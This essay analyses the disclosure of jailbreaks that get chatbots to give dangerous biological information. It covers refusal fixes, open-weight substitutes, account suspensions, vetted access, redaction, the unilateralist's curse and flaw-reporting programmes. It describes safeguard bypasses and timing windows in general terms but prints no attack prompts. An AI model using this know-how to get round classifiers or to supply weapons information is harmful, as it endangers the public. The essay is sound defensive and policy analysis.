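Most people refused by one chatbot can try another company's. Anthropic says many widely known jailbreaks still get past the refusals of most current models, unless the models are also protected by classifiers like its own. If that is right, A is usually well above zero.

Open-weight models are especially important substitutes because later fixes don't reach copies that people have already downloaded. The largest models need expensive hardware, but people can rent it.

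How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. Suppose that when a developer patches its chatbot, the chatbot's help is worth 4, the best open-weight model's help is worth 2, and a poor transcript is worth 1. With the other numbers unchanged, the fix cuts usefulness by 56%. If a new open-weight model catches up with the patched chatbot a year later, the cut falls to 34%, even though the fix still works.

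By the time an open-weight model catches up with the developer's old model, the developer's newest model will probably have improved. Refusal training still has some value then, because it can keep people from using the newest model's additional abilities.

Estimating A requires knowing both what a model can do and how often it complies with requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from early 2025, found that o1 and GPT-4o had about the same level of relevant chemistry knowledge. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, so GPT-4o was more useful to a malicious user.

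The same analysis found little information about open-weight models. Meta said only that it had not detected meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. Both models are now old, and their developers may report more today. The most important evaluation of a downloadable model tests it without safeguards, because users can remove them.

### Suspending accounts and approving users

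Unlike a refusal, which withholds one answer, a suspension cuts off all of a user's access to the model, including help with harmless-looking questions, which may be most of the questions in a long project. It can also prevent someone who already has a dangerous transcript from coming back to have the model explain it.

OpenAI suspended the accounts of the people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in 2025 but did not tell the police. *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious activity, including biological misuse, that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies.

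Sharing information about a suspended user with other companies or the police could matter more than the suspension itself. The user still has every answer they saved and can open another account or move to another chatbot, but moving is less useful if others know about them. There seem to be no published figures on how many suspended users return or go elsewhere.

Esvelt wants AI companies to withhold a wider range of biological information and share it only with approved users. Some companies already do a version of this. In 2025 Anthropic said that before it exempted users from its classifiers, it checked whether their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. People with US security clearances had a separate product.

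OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar plan for the model's hacking abilities, in which only a group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced ones. Restrictions like these let a developer refuse far more questions from the public without cutting off every researcher. But legitimate researchers who work alone or at small institutions may have trouble getting approval.

Approval tends to go to trained people, who are best able to use the information. Vetting must therefore consider what people intend to do as well as what they know, and intentions are harder to check. Someone could also steal an approved user's credentials. Anthropic considers misuse of an exemption unlikely but plausible. Since November 2025, it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of everyone who works there.

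### Why developers concentrate on long projects

Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and leave the model's abilities largely intact. A jailbreak that works once or produces muddled answers is a lower priority.

A slow fix can still reduce the help available to people who need it more than once. Suppose a jailbreak works for three days before the developer blocks it. Someone with one question can get the answer on the first day and keep it forever. But if a user's experiment fails on the tenth day, they can no longer use the jailbreak to find out what went wrong, although they could have used the three days to ask about problems they expected.

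In 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even that limited availability would leave little protection against a person who wanted a single answer and could wait a week. As of February 2026, the company knew of none that had become public since it introduced its stronger classifiers in May 2025, though its searches may have missed some in private groups.

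Peng and colleagues write that rapid response suits harms that require repeated use of a model, because the developer has time to notice and act. It may be inadequate where a single output could directly cause substantial harm. It also works better if people try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for anything serious.

Later refusals would help less if one long session is enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that a person might obtain a detailed plan in a single conversation and then carry it out without further AI help. It thinks people with months to spend would benefit much more from continued help, but says it can't be confident of this. If short conversations do provide substantial help, it believes its safeguards would still reduce the risk meaningfully, but it is less confident of that.

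A posted transcript poses the same problem at a larger scale, because many people can use the result of one session. Anthropic's assumption implies that T is low. Brent and McKelvey's view that a model can put much of an expert's practical knowledge into words suggests that T could be quite high for the transcript of a long session with good questions. No trial has settled how high T is.

Focusing on long projects also suits developers, who can't prevent every leak but can more plausibly promise to interrupt a project that lasts months. The assumption behind this focus may still be right, but outsiders have good reason to want it tested.

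### How much late refusals matter

The argument that later refusal training matters little starts with the people most likely to do serious harm, who are probably few, patient and better trained than average. They may have saved the answer before the fix. If not, they will look for a copy, try other jailbreaks or install an open-weight model. Suppose the fix blocks half of their requests and they take all of those to another model, which gives 3.5 units of help where the original gave 4. The total help they get then falls by only about 6%. Doctors and students, meanwhile, face refusals that do little to stop anyone dangerous.

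A fix may also cover only what someone has reported. Esvelt told the Times that companies can't fix a problem if no expert has warned them about it. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about one notorious microbe may leave it able to answer the same questions about a less famous one. Publicity around the first disclosure may also encourage people to ask about other microbes.

The opposite case is people who have never seen the transcript. Most people who ask a chatbot a dangerous question probably don't know that someone else has already posted an answer. For them, T is close to zero, and the fix works almost as well as it would have before the disclosure. If it blocks 95% of their requests, 30% of those blocked turn to another model, and that model is worth 2, the reduction is about 81%.

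An unpatched model would also keep giving users live help and producing new transcripts on other subjects. The text it has already disclosed does not improve, but if the developer never fixed the flaw, a much better model might have the same problem.

Refusal training added after a disclosure seems more useful against beginners than against trained people who plan carefully, and nobody knows which group accounts for more of the danger. Even against beginners, its benefit depends on the alternative models being worse, which one company can't ensure by itself. When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, warning the other companies may reduce the danger more than improving the developer's own classifier again.

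## Deciding whether to publish a successful extraction

A tester who has obtained a dangerous answer can tell the developer privately, announce that it happened, publish a redacted transcript, or publish everything.

| Choice | What other people can check | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer | The developer can try to reproduce the answer; the public can check nothing | Very little, if the developer stores the report securely |
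| Announce that it happened | Who is making the claim and how the developer responds | The idea that the model can help, and perhaps the subject |
| Publish a redacted transcript | That the model apparently complied, and in what manner | The structure of the answer and anything the redaction missed |
| Publish everything | Whether the answer is correct, for anyone with the expertise | The whole text, and the jailbreak if the prompt is included |

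A tester can start at the top of this list and move down later, but can't move back up.

A successful extraction is hard to redact well. Suppose a chatbot reveals a secret plum jam recipe and the tester publishes the conversation with the quantities blacked out. Readers can see that the chatbot answered, but not whether the jam would set, because that depends on the quantities. If the prompt is still visible, anyone can use it to get the quantities from the same chatbot. A careful tester therefore removes the prompt too, which leaves little evidence that the extraction worked.

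A tester can add a little evidence by publishing a hash of the full transcript, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits the file. An expert who later sees the transcript in confidence can then confirm that nobody has altered it since the hash was published. The hash doesn't show that the chatbot wrote the text.

### What people hold back now

David Relman asked the New York Times to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics of his conversation because he feared inspiring an attack. Kevin Esvelt gave the newspaper some of his chats but kept back others he considered too dangerous to share, according to The Star's copy of the article.

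The Times took a middle course by quoting experts who had read the transcripts, though readers couldn't check the experts' opinions against the text. Withholding is also a matter of degree, since the article described some of the chatbots' ideas in general terms.

People who write benchmarks face a similar decision about whether to publish their questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (2024), which tests knowledge related to weapons, was released after sensitive material had been removed. The questions in the virology test on which ChatGPT outscored 94% of experts have not been made public. Withholding them also keeps them out of training data, but it makes mistakes in the test harder for outsiders to find.

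Some teams that run trials of AI assistance ask biosecurity experts to review a paper for hazardous details before publication. A reviewer may catch something the researchers have stopped noticing, although a reviewer the researchers picked is not fully independent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten people each have the same dangerous transcript, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

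Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that somebody acts on it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone, and that person is likely to be more mistaken in a larger group. If release instead required votes from six of the ten, the chance of a wrong release would fall to about one in 7,000.

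Both figures depend on the errors being independent. If all ten relied on the same mistaken adviser, they would tend to be wrong together, so the chance of release would be closer to 10% and a vote would hardly help.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a release. If publishing would be beneficial but needs the consent of ten reviewers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is the same 65%. A confidentiality agreement that requires the developer's consent gives this kind of veto to the developer, which has to think about its reputation as well as the public's safety.

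Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The people who have the transcript could talk to each other, but they may not know who else has it, and explaining why it is dangerous may disclose the information they are trying to withhold. Or each person could assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group and ask whether they would still publish. In one version of the model, where estimates typically miss the true value by about one unit, the best rule is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 units for two people, or one unit for four.

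A simpler remedy is to follow a shared rule even while disagreeing with it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action. They would rather people defer to existing institutions, such as the screening of risky papers that a group of scientific journals agreed to introduce.

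The usual objection to deference is that it would have prevented a lot of good. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They cite the *Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article as an example of the curse, but say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was a mistake.

Deferring to others on whether to publish seems easier to defend for a dangerous transcript than for unpopular ideas in general, because a tester can usually report the finding without including the instructions. But deference may achieve less than the theoretical model implies, because anyone with a working jailbreak might obtain a similar answer, and some of those people don't care about the common good.

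### Did warnings give al-Qaeda the idea?

People can learn where to look from a warning. The usual example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, sent to its military chief on 15 April 1999. He wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that the weapons were simple to make. The Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

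The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests one warning Zawahiri might have had in mind. In November 1997, the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington. Al-Qaeda's programme began in May 1999, the month after the message, with a budget of only a few thousand dollars.

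But al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction predated the message. It had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. The former CIA director George Tenet dated the interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo. Harmouch (2026) attributes the work to a longstanding ambition, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have led to the biological one.

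Six weeks before Zawahiri's message, *Bin-Ladin Men Reportedly Possess Biological Weapons* (Sharaf-al-Din, 1999) reported a claim that the group already had biological weapons, based on defendants' confessions in an Egyptian military court. Confessions in such a court are weak evidence, and later events suggest that the claim was false.

These accounts are compatible if the ambition came first and the warnings directed it towards biological weapons. Zawahiri's words are unusually direct evidence that the warnings had some effect, though he was trying to persuade a colleague and may have exaggerated. His words are not good evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored biological weapons if Western officials had kept quiet.

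The claim that the weapons were easy to make, which seems to have attracted Zawahiri, also turned out to be wrong for al-Qaeda. Its first scientist couldn't obtain what he needed, Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the group abandoned its laboratory when American forces arrived in 2001.

This suggests that testers should be particularly careful about saying that something is easy. Developers and officials have a reason to act once they know that a chatbot answered questions it should have refused. Adding that it made a particular weapon simple to make would encourage malicious readers to try, and testers often can't know whether the claim is true.

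### Why a software flaw is different

Computer security researchers have an established way of handling dangerous knowledge. They report a flaw privately, give the software's maker a limited time to repair it, and then publish. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated this process since 1988 when a flaw affects several companies.

Publishing a software flaw does limited damage if most users have installed the repair, and it lets customers check that the repair works. But many flaws remain unrepaired. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws that its models had helped find in open-source software, and knew of repairs for only 629.

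An extraction involves both a jailbreak and an answer. A developer can block the jailbreak, as it would a software flaw, so a three-month delay before publishing it makes sense. The answer will still be true after the fix, and publishing it will be just as dangerous after three months unless somebody has used the time to develop a defence such as an antitoxin.

Even the jailbreak may not be fixable in every model. If the jailbreak also works on open-weight models that people have downloaded, a tester who waited for every affected model to be safe would never publish.

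The seriousness of a disclosure can also change over time. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found it beforehand would have given attackers a major advantage, but one that finds it now gives them none, because ordinary scanning tools can find it too. Biological information can also become less valuable in this way if it spreads widely, but by then more people have it and there may still be no defence.

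### Reporting an extraction in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that produce information about biological and other unconventional weapons. But the developer must accept the tester into the programme, the tester must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the developer grades the result by criteria the tester can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

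Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks for hacking. Anyone can submit one for Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

This programme followed the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers used it to make the model identify software flaws. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that its new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

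Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why the hacking programme is more open. That is plausible, but there is also a good reason to treat biology differently, since a biological answer remains dangerous after the safeguards are fixed. This justifies permanently withholding the answer, but not permanently hiding that the safeguards failed.

They propose agreements that would require testers to keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. Testers could still describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could alert governments and other affected developers.

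Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A tester who posts a jailbreak publicly makes it easier to find, and therefore more severe on this scale.

A more ambitious idea is a central body that receives reports and passes them on. A group of 34 researchers proposed one in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), along with legal protection for testers who act in good faith. The body would alert every affected company, set a disclosure delay suited to the flaw, and eventually inform the public. Reports would also state how often the model produces the bad output, which would help readers tell a fluke from a consistent failure.

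Such a body could reduce the unilateralist's curse. If ten testers who didn't know of each other reported the same answer, the body could tell each of them that others had found it and kept quiet, without sharing the text. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a similar clearinghouse for dangerous model abilities, which would also pass reports to people who can prepare defences. Passing on reports matters more for biology than for software, because the developer can't repair the underlying biological danger.

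Part of this system now exists. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (2026) and found that only three allowed anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. They built a tool that prepares one report for many recipients, including CERT/CC. But only a few organisations were receiving reports through it when it launched in July, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

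When a report contains the dangerous answer, each additional recipient holds another copy of it. The tool already refuses to accept child sexual abuse material and directs people to the authorities instead. A similar rule for weapons information would let a tester describe the failure to every recipient and give the answer itself only to someone who needs it.

New laws help less than they might. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems, starting with a warning within 24 hours. That requirement is better suited to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting than to a case where a model has accurately answered a question about a pathogen but nobody has acted on the answer.

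### The case for publicity

Esvelt and other scientists worry that news articles could give malicious readers a road map, but they also hope public scrutiny will make companies improve their products. Esvelt says companies can't fix what no expert has warned them about. Taken literally, that is a reason to tell the company, which a tester can do privately.

The argument for going public is that companies sometimes ignore private warnings. Moonshot answered Mindgard only after the BBC contacted it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told xAI about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous requests. The report included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but xAI sent only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be part of the reason, because a company that acknowledges a danger creates a record that someone could later use against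 it.

Keeping a successful extraction secret also leaves people outside the company uninformed. Because Relman can't name the chatbot he tested, its users and competitors don't know that his warning concerns them. Without published findings, officials deciding whether to regulate AI companies would have to rely largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

These reasons support publishing the name of the model, the date, the general kind of failure, how often it happened and what the developer did about it, but they rarely justify publishing the answer itself. Specialists can check the answer in confidence, and most other readers couldn't judge it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the xAI report, for example, names the company and describes its silence without giving any of the instructions. Readers have to take their word for what the chatbot wrote, but xAI could dispute the account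 by producing its records.
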